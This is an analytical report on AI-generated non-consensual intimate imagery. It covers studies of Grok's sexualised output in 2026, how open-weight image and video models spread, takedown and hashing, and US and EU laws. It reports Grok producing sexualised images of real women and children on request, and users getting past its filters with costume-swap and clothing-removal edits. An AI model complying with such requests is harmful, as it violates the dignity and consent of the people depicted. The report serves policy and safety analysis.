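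Classification errors could shift the estimate by several hundred thousand images, about ten times as much as chance. CCDH used an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort the images. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that belong in the category. Multiplying a count by precision and dividing it by recall corrects for the classifier's errors. A precision of 91% and a recall of 99.4% would give an F1 of 95% and a corrected total of about 2.75 million. If the two numbers were swapped, the F1 would be the same but the total would be about 3.28 million.

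To count images of children, CCDH's staff checked every flagged image by hand and kept only those in which the person was clearly a minor. This removed images flagged by mistake but could not add those the model had failed to flag, so the count of 101 is more likely to be too low than too high. CCDH also estimated that Grok made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which it did not include in the 23,338.

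The biggest problem with the figure of 3 million is how people interpret it. CCDH counted any realistic image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not distinguish edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. Musk's bikini picture fits the definition, though he shared it himself. The figure is a good estimate of how much sexualised imagery Grok posted, but the number of people Grok wronged is unknown.

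Conger and colleagues used a similar method and reached a lower figure. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from January 1 to 7. One model identified images of women, the other classified those images as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

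This is consistent with CCDH's 3 million, which also includes men and children. CCDH estimated almost 2 million for women, according to an Independent article reposted by Newswav. The two teams used different samples and software but reached close estimates for women. A third analysis, by researcher Genevieve Oh, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images per hour on January 5 and 6, according to Futurism. At that rate, Grok would have made about 1.4 million in nine days.

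### What researchers found after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied the weeks after the January restrictions. In late 2025 they had asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X had refused. So they set up ten accounts that visited the page of Grok's public replies at random times and recorded the latest conversations, usually about 20 per visit. Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

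An open-weight AI model, Qwen3.5, then analysed the text and pictures in each conversation. It flagged 2,643 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. One of the researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented. Excluding these leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%.

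The range from 2.94% to 3.05% therefore reflects two ways of treating consent and is not a margin of error. The real uncertainty is larger, because people disagree about what counts as NCII. Three of the researchers independently labelled the same 200 conversations. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.725 on whether the user had asked for NCII and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied, which is respectable but not close to unanimous. They differed over whether an image was intimate, whether the person was real and whether two pictures showed the same person. To spare the others from disturbing material, only one person reviewed the 2,643 flagged conversations, so a stricter or more lenient reviewer could have produced a noticeably different count.

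The study may also have missed cases. Qwen3.5 seemed to overlook very few in the test of 200 conversations, but it had flagged half of those, compared with only about 5% of the full dataset. If it wrongly passed one in 100 of the 47,398 conversations it didn't flag, it would have missed about 470 cases, and the true rate would be about 4%.

In the confirmed cases, users asked Grok to make clothing more revealing (60.4%), swap it for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit (54.1%) or remove it (42.2%), and many made several such requests in one conversation. Only 5.2% of the cases involved a request for a bikini. Some users supplied two pictures, one of the victim and one of a costume, and asked Grok to combine them, a request that can be worded entirely innocently.

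About 81% of the people shown appeared to be women or girls. Qwen3.5 classed nearly a quarter of them as private individuals, but that share is very rough because it chose the right category, such as celebrity or private individual, only 52% of the time.

### Why 65% and 3% do not measure improvement

The figures of 65% for January and 3% for March come from two studies that measured different things, so they don't show that sexualised images fell from 65% to 3% of Grok's output.

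| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 | February 19 to March 27 |
| Unit | Images | Images | Conversations |
| What counted | Any realistic sexualised person, including anyone in swimwear | Sexualised images of women | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Considered the request | No | No | Yes |
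| Who could get images from @Grok | Everyone, until the last day or so | Everyone, until the last day or so | Paying subscribers |
| Result | 65% | At least 41% | 2.94% to 3.05% |

If someone had asked Grok for a picture of an invented woman in a bikini on a beach, CCDH would have counted it, but the Delft researchers would not. The Delft definition would have given a figure below 65% for January's images, but nobody knows how far below.

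The samples also differ. The Delft team could not examine 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, some perhaps because X had removed them for breaking its rules. If all 1,436 had been NCII, the rate would have been almost 6%. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank.

The nonprofit AI Forensics comes closer to a fair comparison, because it sampled Grok's images before and after the first restrictions. It found that 55% of the images of people in its sample from December 25 to January 1 showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that by January 13 and 14, the share was close to 10% of the images sampled. The first percentage covers only images of people and the second may cover all images, so the real fall may be smaller than it looks.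 It is still large, and the number of images had fallen too.

Grok therefore almost certainly posted far fewer sexualised images in public by mid-January than at the peak. It is less clear how much NCII remained. The Delft team confirmed 1,526 cases, or about 41 a day, in its sample alone.

### What each restriction could have stopped

Limiting access to paying subscribers was bound to reduce the number of images, since most people who had joined in for fun would not pay to continue. Conger and colleagues report that the number fell significantly. Most of the drop in AI Forensics' figures also came before the January 14 announcement. But xAI says it had also begun blocking sexualised requests to @Grok on January 8, and interest may have been fading. Nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the paywall.

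The paywall could not stop anyone willing to pay. If it worked as announced, all 839 users behind the Delft team's confirmed cases were subscribers. It also covered only the @Grok account at first, so people without a subscription could still use the "Edit Image" button or Grok's own app and website. Its main benefit was that payment details make abusers easier to identify, which helps only if the company acts against them.

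The block on undressing edits was better aimed, because it applied to subscribers too and left ordinary edits alone. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had extended the block to the app and website on January 14, but the journalists' tests suggest that it did not work there. It also worked poorly on X, given that 42% of the Delft team's cases involved removing clothes or exposing more skin. One likely reason is that X described the rule as covering "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and users could try many other requests. A stronger filter would compare the edited image with the original photograph and refuse to post it if the edit made a real person look more sexual. That would also catch the costume swaps, though it would wrongly block some fashion pictures and jokes.

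The national blocks could stop people in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines from using Grok, even for harmless purposes, unless they disguised their location. But the blocks gave little protection to the people in the images, because a user in another country could still use Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo. X's own restriction on images in places "where such content is illegal" has the same weakness, since it depends on the user's location, not the victim's.

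Blocks can still put pressure on a company. X announced its limits on undressing four days after Indonesia acted, but it was also facing investigations in several countries, and the British prime minister had raised the possibility of a ban, so the effect of the blocks can't be separated from the rest. All three governments restored access by February 1, before anyone had published good evidence that the new safeguards worked, and the Delft data show that abuse continued later that month. The governments would have had more influence over X if they had asked for test results before lifting the blocks.

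X later gave users a switch to stop Grok from editing their pictures. In a test by The Verge, reposted in techyes' *X grok ai deepfakes* (2026), the switch blocked only edits requested by tagging @Grok in a reply. Even a switch that covered every method would not protect a woman whose picture someone else had posted, or who did not know about the setting.

Banning abusive users could have prevented up to 45% of the cases in the Delft data. Nine people made 309 of the 1,526 cases, or about a fifth. Another 161 people had more than one case each, and together these 170 repeat users made 857. If xAI had banned each of them after the first case, it would have prevented at most 857 − 170 = 687 cases. Banning only the nine would have prevented at most 300.

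Those figures could be too high, because banned users can open new accounts, although having to pay again would discourage some. They could also be too low, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations. Some people with one recorded case had probably offended before, and xAI could have caught them earlier. Bans cannot prevent a first offence, and 839 cases in the sample were the first recorded for that user.

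A person would also need to check the evidence before each ban. The Delft reviewer rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 conversations that Qwen3.5 had flagged, so a company that relied on this model alone would have punished many innocent users. X says it suspended accounts for repeated or serious violations and reported some to the police, but it has not published how many. In *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, Moon (2026) reports that xAI also sued a man in July for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. A lawsuit may deter other users, but it comes long after the harm is done.

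The most effective measure would have been for xAI to switch off image generation by @Grok on December 28, the day X Corp. says it began its crisis protocol. This would have prevented all 4.4 million images that Conger and colleagues counted, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Some users would have moved to the app, but Grok would not have published the images they made there. The companies would have temporarily lost a feature that the account had offered for only nine months. Google had accepted a similar loss in 2024, when it stopped Gemini from drawing people because of historically inaccurate pictures.

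The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended a suspension of this kind, covering all of the companies' products, until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies said the suspension was unwarranted but agreed to other recommendations, including yearly independent audits. By June they had not shown that the safeguards worked, and the commissioner left the case open.

Restrictions on Grok could not remove the images it had already published. On January 15, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X, according to Holyrood. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

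## Models and images that have already been copied

Every restriction on Grok relied on the companies' control over the model and the website, which nobody has over a copy on a stranger's computer. Once models or images have spread, the realistic aims are to slow further copying and make the copies harder to find and use.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file, and anyone who downloads it can run the model offline for years. The developer doesn't see the requests or the output, and usually doesn't know who has the file. If the developer deletes the original, the copies still work and their owners can upload them somewhere else. Many owners fine-tune their copies, so a search for the original file would miss these altered versions.

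Developers often attach a licence to their model that forbids abuse. To enforce it, they would have to learn that someone had broken it, identify that person and sue. This could work against a company that openly sells a nudification app, but the developer has no way of knowing when someone makes fake nudes at home. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) consider usage terms effectively unenforceable for open-weight models.

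A filter supplied with the weights is just as weak, because a user can switch it off by changing one line of code.

GPT-4chan is an early example of a model that was withdrawn too late. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open-weight model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is full of racist abuse. He let the model post on the board and put its weights on Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. After other researchers protested, Hugging Face blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and the block had no effect on those copies. Anyone with the skill could also have repeated the fine-tuning, because the original model and a large archive of the posts were public.

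### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Two image generators from 2022 show how much a developer's choices before release can matter. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted model. It removed sexual images from the training data, had outside testers attack the system, and filtered requests and finished pictures. It also blocked celebrities' names, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake nudes of particular people on a large scale.

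Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August, with a licence, a user agreement and a removable filter. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that contained pornography and some CSAM. At first people used it mainly to make fakes of celebrities, because the training data included many pictures of them. In September a technique called DreamBooth let people teach such a model a new face from three to five photographs. Hobbyists then added simple interfaces and versions trained on pornography, and others built nudification apps on top, so that a person with no technical skill could make a fake nude of a classmate in minutes.

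OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data and kept the model's weights private. Stable Diffusion differed in both respects, so comparing the two can't show which choice mattered more. Hosting alone is not enough, because xAI kept control of Grok and still let it produce millions of sexualised images.

### Which models people use for sexual videos

Kamachee and colleagues argue that open video generators are now repeating the history of Stable Diffusion. They selected every general-purpose open video model on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before October 8, 2025, which gave them ten families of models. They then searched for each name on three sexual and three non-sexual Reddit forums, on the model library CivitAI, and on a site that archives CivitAI's models. They used the number of results to calculate each family's share of sexual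 and non-sexual material.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the family's share of sexual results, and the second is its share of other results.

| Model family | Reddit search results | Models on CivitAI and the archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | No data |
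| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion account for about 86% of the sexual results on Reddit. Wan also dominates CivitAI, but it made nearly as large a share of the harmless videos there, so much of its lead reflects general popularity. Kamachee and colleagues name all four families as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan, whose share of sexual material exceeds its share of other material in all three comparisons, but weak for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, for which this is true in only one comparison each.

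These figures count search results, which may include complaints that a model doesn't work. They also cover all sexual content, including videos of fictional adults, because a search can't show whether anyone depicted consented. The researchers had no way to check their plausible assumption that models popular for pornography in general are also popular for NCII.

Kamachee and colleagues also looked for safeguards in the developers' published reports. Five of the ten families have a licence that prohibits NCII, including Stable Video Diffusion, which had the largest share of sexual results on Reddit. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering sexual material from Wan's training data, which is not enough for outsiders to see why the filtering helped so little. None of the developers reported testing what their model would produce after someone fine-tuned it for abuse.

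### Filtering the next model's training data

Stability AI's releases come close to an experiment on training data. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, the company automatically filtered adult images out of the data. Users complained that the new model was bad at generating nudity and celebrities. SDXL, released in July 2023, could produce sexual images again. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on such material, though the company did not say in its technical report whether it had.

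| Version | Adult images in the training data | Sexual fine-tuned models on CivitAI | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall in sexual models from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates the filter's effect. The ratios imply that users had made about 76,000 other models from version 1.x but only about 930 from version 2.x, so they had largely abandoned version 2.x for harmless purposes too. The ratio of sexual to other models accounts for this drop in use, and it still fell by more than half.

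Some users probably left because of the filter. If so, the filter worked, but Stability AI lost part of its audience, which gives other developers a reason not to adopt a similar filter. Those users could keep using version 1.x, so a filtered model reduces abuse slowly, as unfiltered ones become outdated, and only if no competitor releases an unfiltered successor of similar quality.

Further training can restore what a filter removed, as it did in the experiment with "child wearing glasses", and it can also reverse most unlearning. But someone has to collect suitable pictures and do the training. A developer can also offer a new model as a hosted service first, see how people abuse it, and publish the weights only after fixing the worst problems. This is cheap for a company that already runs such a service, but may be too expensive for a university.

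### Moderation by model libraries

Most people download open models from an online library, so the library's rules matter even though it can't delete the copies on users' computers. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, CivitAI banned models that imitate real people. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. But Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

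Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied posts on 4chan and Reddit from June to November 2025 in *It Takes a Forum*. On 4chan, mentions of tools for making fake nudes rose briefly in July and August, which may mean that CivitAI's former users were looking for replacements. The data begin after the ban, so these mentions can't be compared with earlier levels. One user complained that he could no longer find models of particular celebrities. The ban had made abuse less convenient for him, though others were still making and sharing such models privately.

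Model libraries could do more to find abusive models without waiting for complaints. Kamachee and colleagues searched CivitAI and Hugging Face for words that often signal such models and found more than 29,000 matches. Moderators could use suggestive names to decide which models to check first, though a name doesn't prove what a model does.

### Do obstacles help if determined users get through?

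Kamachee and colleagues argue that one careful developer can still make a difference when unfiltered models are already public, because most people are not very determined. They are replying to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that such care achieves nothing once those models are available. They cite research on digital piracy, which found that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the pirated copies still existed.

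Piracy is an imperfect comparison, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the film legally, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful version to buy. Still, many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them would give up if making one took an evening instead of two minutes.

But one skilled person can turn a model into an app that removes these obstacles for everyone else. Skilled users also teach beginners. Medeiros and colleagues found that 56% of the named 4chan users who started posting generated images during their study had previously been in contact with someone who gave instructions or shared tools. Making a model hard to download therefore achieves little unless the apps and tutorials are also hard to find.

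Heavy users are also the least likely to give up. In the Delft team's data on Grok, nine people accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Obstacles will therefore probably reduce the number of offenders by a larger percentage than the number of images. They are still worthwhile, because a girl whose classmate gives up has one fewer person making fakes of her.

### The case for publishing weights

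Open models have advantages, and several studies in this field depended on them. Gupta and Brown could compare four generations of Stable Diffusion because all four were available, including versions that a hosting company might have withdrawn. The Delft researchers used an open model to analyse Grok's conversations. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding what everyone else may study or create, and lets people work on private material without sending it to an operator.

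Kamachee and colleagues don't propose a ban, because they expect powerful open models to appear whatever any one country does and because adults can make sexual images with everyone's consent. A model needs nearly the same abilities to make those images as to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so a developer can't remove one capability and fully preserve the other.

None of these benefits, except consensual adult material, requires training a general-purpose video generator on pornography. A developer can publish the weights of a model trained on filtered data and keep most of the advantages. The filtering would disadvantage adults who want to make lawful sexual videos, but they could use a separate service that checks consent.

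### How notice and takedown works

A published image is easier to deal with than a published model, because it usually sits on a website whose owner can delete it. The usual remedy is notice and takedown, in which the person affected tells the platform about the image and the platform removes it. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, as described in Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, the procedure works as follows:

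1. The person shown finds the image, or learns about it from someone else.
2. She sends the platform a signed request with her contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. Someone she authorises can do this for her, and a parent can do it for a child.
3. The platform checks that the request is complete and finds the image.
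4. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, it removes the image and makes reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
5. If it fails to do so, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

The procedure can't begin until someone finds the image, and many victims never learn that it exists. Even when the platform meets the deadline, other users have up to two days to save the picture and post it elsewhere, and each website where it appears requires a separate request. Removal can also be incomplete, as when X deleted posts containing Grok's pictures but left the image files accessible at their direct URLs.

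The deadline may also lead platforms to delete lawful pictures by mistake. They risk a large penalty for leaving up an abusive image, but little more than an angry user for deleting a lawful one. A cautious company will therefore remove pictures when in doubt, which gives dishonest complainants a way to get lawful material deleted.

### Matching copies by digital fingerprint

Platforms use hashes, or digital fingerprints, to check uploads against images they have removed, because staff can't compare them all by hand. Developers also use hashes to find known CSAM in training data. An exact hash identifies only perfect copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. To find altered copies, platforms use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

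A simple perceptual hash works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. Write 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for every other square.
4. Compare the resulting 64 digits with those of each image on a list, and report a match if only a few digits differ.

Making the picture smaller or slightly darker hardly changes the digits, but cropping or mirroring it may change many of them, so the platform has to decide how many differences to allow.

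Suppose a platform counts two fingerprints as a match when they differ in no more than ten digits. If the digits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, two such pictures would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons. But a platform that checks 10 million uploads a day against a million fingerprints makes ten trillion comparisons, so it would get about 100,000 false matches daily. If it allowed only five differences, it would get about five false matches a day but would miss more of the altered copies. The true number of false matches would be higher, because real pictures are less random than coin tosses. Many have similar layouts, such as a pale figure in the middle of a dark room. Commercial systems use longer and more sophisticated fingerprints, but they too must choose between more false matches and more missed copies.

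Even a perfect matching system finds only pictures that someone has already reported. If an abuser makes a second fake from the same photograph, it has a new fingerprint, so the system will not match it. A match also does not show whether the person consented to this particular use.

Fingerprints let victims report an intimate picture without sending it to a company, which they may not want to do. With StopNCII.org, an adult can create the fingerprint on her own phone and share only that with participating platforms. This can block the picture before anyone posts it, provided she has a copy and the abuser uses a participating platform.

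US law sets a low minimum for matching. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find only "known identical copies", and Orrick points out that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable. On a narrow reading, a platform could comply by using exact hashes alone, which would miss any copy with an added caption.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act since 2025

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The Act immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or synthetic, according to *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, an article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The Act doesn't cover someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private, because the offence is publication.

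Platforms had a year to prepare for the 48-hour duty, which took effect on May 19, 2026. It applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry users' material, such as social networks and video-sharing sites. According to the National Law Review, it also covers sites that regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate images, whoever supplies them.

Before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. On the day of the deadline, it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026).

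A day later the FTC warned 12 nudification websites. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC alleged the sites gave people no way to request removal, and that it threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC letter says only that staff had "reason to believe" the site was breaking the law, which is not a formal finding.

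The warnings also show how little the Act can do about such businesses. The Act does not ban undressing people in photographs, so the FTC objected to the missing complaint procedure. A nudification site could meet the 48-hour duty by adding a complaint form and answering every request on time, while continuing to sell fake nudes.

Prosecutors have also used the criminal part of the Act. Orrick mentions two arrests that the US attorney's office in eastern New York announced. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, issued in September 2026, gives further instructions for people whose images are still online after 48 hours. None of these steps shows how often platforms meet the deadline. Measuring that would require the FTC to publish how many valid requests platforms received and what share they fulfilled on time.

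### Did the Act's passage reduce the sharing of fakes?

The best evidence so far concerns the months after Congress passed the Act, when platforms did not yet have to remove anything. The House approved the bill on April 28, 2025, and Trump was clearly going to sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual fakes, closed permanently after a "critical service provider" withdrew its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examined whether people then shared fewer fakes elsewhere.

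The researchers collected data from three forums between November 1, 2024 and September 30, 2025. On 4chan, they studied a board for sexual requests, where 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for fake sexual images of real people, often girlfriends, colleagues or classmates. They called the other two forums Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Both carry many kinds of pornography, with separate categories for fakes or AI-generated images.

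A simple comparison of posts before and after April 28 would be misleading, because a whole forum may be growing or shrinking. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, which is a prediction of what would have happened without the events. They built it from the forum's other categories of pornography, which the Act should not have affected:

predicted posts in week t = s₁ × Y₁(t) + s₂ × Y₂(t) + … + sₙ × Yₙ(t)

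Here Y₁(t) is the number of posts in the first comparison category in week t, and s₁ is that category's share in the mixture. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. A program finds the shares that make the prediction match the actual number of fakes as closely as possible before April 28, then uses the same shares to calculate the prediction for later weeks.

Suppose that until April, 70% of the posts in one category plus 30% of the posts in another matched the number in the category for fakes. If the first category later has 1,000 posts in a week and the second has 2,000, the prediction is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 1,300 fakes. If people actually post 1,500, the gap is 200.

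The researchers judged whether a gap was unusual by repeating the calculation for each of the other categories, as if the events had targeted that category. For each one, they compared the prediction's error after April 28 with its error before. A given category would rank first of 27 on this measure by chance about once in 27 times.

| Forum and category | Average gap in posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
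| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Activity rose clearly above the prediction on Websites A and B, where more new or returning users were also posting. The gap between actual and predicted activity was largest on 4chan, but that result is statistically the weakest, because a category can rank first of ten by chance 10% of the time. The last two results in the table are not unusual enough to count as a rise or a fall. The researchers found no significant fall in any category.

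Former users of MrDeepfakes may account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than its average near the end, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people were sharing more fakes overall as well as moving to other sites.

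The cause of the growth is harder to determine. The bill's passage and the closure of MrDeepfakes were a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the start of their comparison back to March 16, the average gap in posts hardly changed, at 763 a week. Users may have been reacting to the British law, anticipating the American one, or doing neither. 4chan was also offline from April 14 to 25 after an incident, so its return to normal is hard to interpret.

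Better image and video generators could also have increased the number of fakes in 2025. The comparison categories are mostly ordinary pornography, so they would not have risen with the technology in the same way. A synthetic control can correct for a trend that affects the whole forum, but not for one that affects only AI-generated images.

The study is therefore good evidence that a new criminal law and the loss of one large website did not noticeably reduce sharing on these forums. It does not cover the 48-hour duty, which began almost eight months after the data end. That duty may have little effect on some of the sites. Website A appears to ignore removal requests, and its technical records link it to Belize. Posts on 4chan usually disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. Website B generally complies with requests, and the duty may make the most difference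 there.

The forum users in Medeiros and colleagues' study knew about the Act and were mostly unconcerned. When one asked whether anyone had been arrested, another said no and pointed out that people still posted celebrity fakes every day. Those conversations took place before May 2026. Visible enforcement could change such attitudes, since users who expect no consequences have little reason to stop.

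### Acting on the whole supply chain

The website MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for sexual fakes in 2018. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, argue that such replacements will keep appearing as long as each measure targets one image, app or website. They identify 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find or profit from these images, from training datasets to payment systems. Many of these technologies belong to large companies that a regulator can easily reach.

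Nudification websites depend heavily on such companies. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 of these sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Another investigation found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Together, the apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million, part of which went to Apple and Google. Not every download led to a fake nude, but the apps were easy to find.

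Each kind of company can apply a different form of pressure:

- Hosts and other technical providers can take a site offline, as one did with MrDeepfakes.
- Payment firms can cut off its income.
- App stores can remove an app or threaten to. Apple threatened to remove Grok over sexualised images, according to a letter reported in April 2026.
- Search engines can stop sending people to nudification tools and show a warning instead.

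In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment firms and search engines to take such steps. Few laws target these companies. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate fakes and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies, while most of the others punished individuals.

Some evidence suggests that pressure works. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps after press coverage, and CivitAI changed its rules partly because of its payment providers. Medeiros and colleagues found that Reddit users largely stopped promoting one popular app after its operator reserved the right to cancel credits earned by recruiting others, although some moved to rival apps.

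When a supply-chain measure closed MrDeepfakes, activity on other sites went up. Site owners can look for another host, or accept cryptocurrency when card companies refuse them. Acting against many services at once should make this harder, but nobody has tested it. Ding and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how a measure against one technology affects the others. It isn't clear which models most nudification apps use, so a regulator can't easily trace an app back to the developer of its model.

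Broad measures could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A payment firm that drops every site with nudity would cut off performers who sell pictures of themselves, and a search engine that hides every page containing the word "deepfake" would hide advice for victims. Companies should therefore act on evidence that a service offers to undress people without their consent. They should also explain their decisions and let owners appeal, though a site that advertises nudification will rarely have good grounds for an appeal.

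## Laws aimed at the system and its makers

Hosts, app stores and payment firms mostly decide for themselves whether to drop a nudification site. Lawmakers can rely less on those decisions by placing legal duties on the companies that build and run generative systems. The law can ban a type of tool, require companies to assess and reduce risks, make them pay for harm, demand approval before release, or order them to withdraw a system or delete a model. These options differ in when they take effect and in how much an authority must prove, which largely determines how fast it can act.

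### Banning a kind of tool

An EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through the Digital Omnibus, a package that mostly simplifies or postpones other duties. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* shows that the member states' governments agreed their position on March 13, less than nine months before the ban took effect. In the final vote, the European Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. Because the vote covered the whole package, the abstentions are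 weak evidence of how much support the ban had.

The ban on intimate images of adults has four elements. The wording in the table comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Element | Exact words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" | Offering the system to others, or using it |
| Material | "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" | Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban |
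| Subject | "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities" | Pictures of invented adults also fall outside it |
| Consent | "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" | The person must have agreed to this particular picture |

A separate provision bans systems that generate CSAM, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national law". According to the preamble, this defence can cover people who test whether a system complies, so each country can decide whether to protect them.

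The AI Act places these duties on providers, who offer a system under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. The Act does not count private individuals as deployers, so a boy who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a classmate is subject to criminal law instead.

An authority can prove a provider's breach in two ways. If making such images is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudification app, it needs to prove little else. For a general image generator, it has to show three things:

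1. The system's design or features make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. A user can get that output "without requiring significant technical modification".
3. The provider has no "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that "reliably prevent" the output and "correct observed or reported misuse".

The preamble lists examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and ways to detect abusive users. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. "Sufficiently reduce" is a weaker standard than "reliably prevent", and the regulation gives no number for either. If a service edits a million photographs a day and its safeguards fail once in 10,000 edits, it makes 100 fakes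 a day. The Commission's guidelines might settle whether such a failure rate is acceptable, but they were still a draft when the ban took effect, and a consultation on them was open until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, but a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000, less than four weeks' revenue. Against a business like that, the power to take the product off the market matters more than the fine.

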